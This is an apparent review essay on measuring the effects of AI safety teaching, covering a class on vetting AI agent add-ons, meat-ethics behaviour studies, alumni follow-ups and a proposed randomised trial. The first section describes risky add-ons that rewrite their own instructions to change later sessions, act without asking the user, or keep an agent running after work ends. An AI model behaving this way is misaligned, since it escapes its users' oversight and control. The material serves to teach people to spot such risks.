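*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a class that comes closer to teaching a practical safety skill. The "skills" in the title are add-ons for AI agents, made up of written instructions and settings, sometimes with a small program. Someone who installs an add-on authorises the agent to follow its instructions until they remove it, and the agent may interpret those instructions differently each time.

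The class took place in two cybersecurity courses at the University of Washington Tacoma in spring 2026. Students inspected three add-ons that looked useful:

- One saved reminders about assignments in its own instruction file, where they could change what the agent did in later sessions.
- Another let the agent do routine maintenance without asking the user before each action.
- The third kept the agent running after the user had finished work.

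The program in each add-on was harmless, so students could find the danger only by reading the instructions and settings. They first decided on their own whether to approve the add-on, require changes or reject it. For example, they could approve the reminder add-on if it saved its notes in a different file. Then they ran a security scanner, revised their recommendations and compared them in groups.

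Eleven of the 22 students volunteered to answer surveys before and after the class. Their confidence in deciding what should happen before someone installs an add-on rose from 3.3 to 4.4 out of 5, and in applying the inspection method from 2.7 to 4.2. Wen and colleagues treat these figures as measures of confidence, not proof of learning. This distinction matters because daily AI users in Rutgers' survey were far more confident than other people but knew hardly any more.

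The written answers are more informative. When asked before the class what they would check, only one of the 11 students mentioned reading an add-on's instructions. Afterwards, six said that an inspection has to cover how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. The instructors also noticed that students tended to call an add-on safe once they had found nothing wrong with its code, which is a mistake specific enough to test for.

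The researchers could have checked whether students stopped making it by comparing the first and final recommendations on each student's worksheet, but they did not collect the worksheets as data. Better final recommendations might also have come from the scanner, since it flagged exactly one problem in each add-on and some students only copied down what it found. Wen and colleagues plan a larger study with add-ons that students haven't seen before.

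The assignment in the AI policy module also gives limited evidence of students' skill. Weichert and colleagues asked 18 groups to propose a policy to prevent the harm each had explored. Many wrote little more than that the model shouldn't produce the harmful answer, though some suggested filters or extra training. The researchers partly attributed this to their own brief instructions, and they marked the work for completion rather than quality. The Japanese course described earlier did mark students' test plans, but only at the end.

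### Whether a lesson changes what people do

There doesn't seem to be a controlled study of how AI safety teaching affects students' later behavior. The best evidence comes from philosophy, where Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested whether a lesson on the ethics of eating meat changed what students bought for lunch.

The study involved 1,332 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. For one week, some discussion groups read an article against eating meat and debated it for 50 minutes, while others did the same with an article about giving to charity. Students could also watch a short video on their topic. The researchers later obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students.

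Before the lesson, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was 45% among students who had discussed meat and still 52% among the rest. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable difference. His earlier research had found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on measures such as giving to charity and answering students' emails.

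In spring, the researchers controlled enrolment so that students were split almost randomly between groups that met at the same time, but they couldn't do this in autumn. All the assistants who taught about meat were vegetarians. In a separate test, students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and 10% of each group bought a meatless meal. That test was too small to rule out an effect of several percentage points in either direction.

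*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) dealt with some of these problems in a second study. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among 113 students who had the lesson, and hardly changed among 226 students who weren't on the courses. The fall was about the same whether or not the teaching assistant was vegetarian, so the assistants' own diets probably don't explain the first study's result. Students again weren't randomly assigned to the comparison group, but the researchers had published their main analysis plan in advance.

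The second study also shows why surveying students' attitudes is a poor substitute for measuring their behavior. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, so a survey alone would have found a large change. But among students who agreed after the lesson, 20% of purchases contained meat, compared with 26% among those who didn't agree.

Effects like this may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and others of 215 economics students, in which half the classes had a lesson on the climate and health effects of meat. Among students who had the lesson, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases right after it, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

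The meat studies show that a short lesson can change conduct, but they give little reason to expect an effect of the same size at work. A lesson can influence lunch more easily because students choose it nearly every day, the vegetarian option is on the same menu, and no boss objects. An engineer might face a decision about an unsafe AI system once in several years, under pressure to finish.

### What graduates of safety courses do next

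Follow-up studies of AI safety courses look at participants' careers, and most come from the organisations that run the courses. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers 342 people who were offered places that year. BlueDot estimates that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. Using online profiles and a survey in January 2024, it found that 123 (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

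BlueDot found that 85 of the 105 extra people had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and it thinks the course only helped them do so sooner or better. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. Those 20 are about 6% of the people offered places.

Even those 20 might have ended up in AI safety without the course, because ChatGPT came out between the course and the follow-up, and the field attracted far more attention. As a rough comparison, BlueDot could have looked up the 108 people it turned down out of 450 applicants. They were probably weaker candidates on average, but if a quarter of them also worked in AI safety by 2024, the 36% would look much less impressive. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* acknowledges that directly measuring its graduates'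 impact is very difficult.

MATS, a selective research fellowship, had similar results. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of the 72 alumni who answered a survey were working on AI alignment or control. Since only 46% of alumni replied, the share among all alumni could be from about 36%, if none of the others did such work, to about 90%, if all of them did. It also lists three alumni who worked on making AI more capable, two of them on training models at Anthropic. People who think AI is advancing too fast might not count their work as a success for a safety programme.

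A compulsory course would need a different measure of success, because most of its students would never work in AI safety.

### Why an elective looks better than it is

Comparing volunteers with other students can be misleading. In an invented example, a department has 200 students, 80 of whom are concerned about AI risk. An elective on AI safety attracts 40 students, 32 of whom were already concerned. The department surveys all 200 students at the beginning and end of term.

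| Group | Students | Concerned at the start | Concerned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the elective | 40 | 32 (80%) | 36 (90%) |
| Did not take it | 160 | 48 (30%) | 48 (30%) |

At the end of term, 90% of the students who took the course are concerned, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The gap was already 50 percentage points before the first class, and concern among those who took the course rose by only 10 points. A department that surveyed students only at the end of term might credit the course with the whole 60-point gap.

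Even those 10 points, which represent four students, may not be due to the course. A major AI incident during the term might have had more effect on students who were already following the subject than on their classmates. Some students might also have told the lecturer what they thought she wanted to hear.

The result is even less useful for predicting what a compulsory course would do. Only eight unconcerned students chose the elective, and a net four became concerned. Students who choose to spend a term on a danger they don't believe in are probably unusually curious or open to persuasion, so the 112 unconcerned students who didn't take the course would probably be less likely to change their minds.

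### A trial of a compulsory module

A university could avoid these problems by deciding at random who gets the teaching first. Suppose it plans a four-hour module on AI safety for a compulsory engineering course with 600 students in 24 class sections of 25. It could run the trial like this:

1. All students take a short survey and a practical test before the module.
2. A computer chooses 12 sections at random to have the module that term. The other 12 spend the same four hours on an unrelated topic, such as technical writing.
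3. Everyone takes a new version of the test at the end of term.
4. The researchers follow up both groups a year later.
5. The second group then gets the module.

The university has to wait until after the follow-up to teach the second group. If it taught that group the next term, as is more usual, both groups would have taken the module by the follow-up, leaving no untaught group for comparison. Students must also choose their sections before anyone knows which ones will have the module, or those interested in AI could switch into them.

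Researchers need to assign teachers to sections as carefully as they assign students. In the first meat study, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical ranged from 27% to 59%, depending on which assistant had taught the lesson. If each lecturer taught one section of each kind, an inspiring lecturer would benefit both sides of the trial.

For the test, students could judge six unfamiliar add-ons for AI agents, three of them safe so that a student who rejected everything wouldn't get full marks. Some of the dangerous ones should combine harmless programs with risky instructions, to check whether students make the mistake that Wen and colleagues saw in class. The markers shouldn't know which group each student was in.

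The follow-up should record what students do, preferably without asking them to describe it. For example, a later design course could give everyone an AI tool with a planted fault, and researchers could count how many students check its output without a reminder. This raises an ethical problem because it deceives students. Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who examined students' food purchases without telling them, discuss that deception openly. A university would need approval from an ethics committee, and it could tell students about the fault when the project ended.

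The analysis should also include students who skipped the module. Schwitzgebel and colleagues excluded 174 students who missed their discussion, which makes sense for studying how a lesson affects people who attend. But a university that wants to know what a requirement achieves has to count everyone it applies to, because some students will skip compulsory classes too.

Students in the same section share a teacher and influence one another, so their results are not independent. To allow for this, researchers divide the number of students by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of students in each section and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that lies between sections. If *m* is 25 and *ρ* is 0.05, the divisor is 2.2, and 600 students provide about as much information as 273 independent ones. If about half of the students passed the test, the trial would have an 80% chance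 of detecting a difference of 17 percentage points in the pass rate.

That is probably enough for the end-of-term test, since a module that teaches a specific skill should produce a large difference. It is not enough for the follow-up if the effect on conduct is as small as the seven-point fall in the first meat study. Detecting a seven-point difference in a yes-or-no outcome would take roughly 3,500 students in 140 sections, and more if some drop out, so several universities would have to run the trial together.
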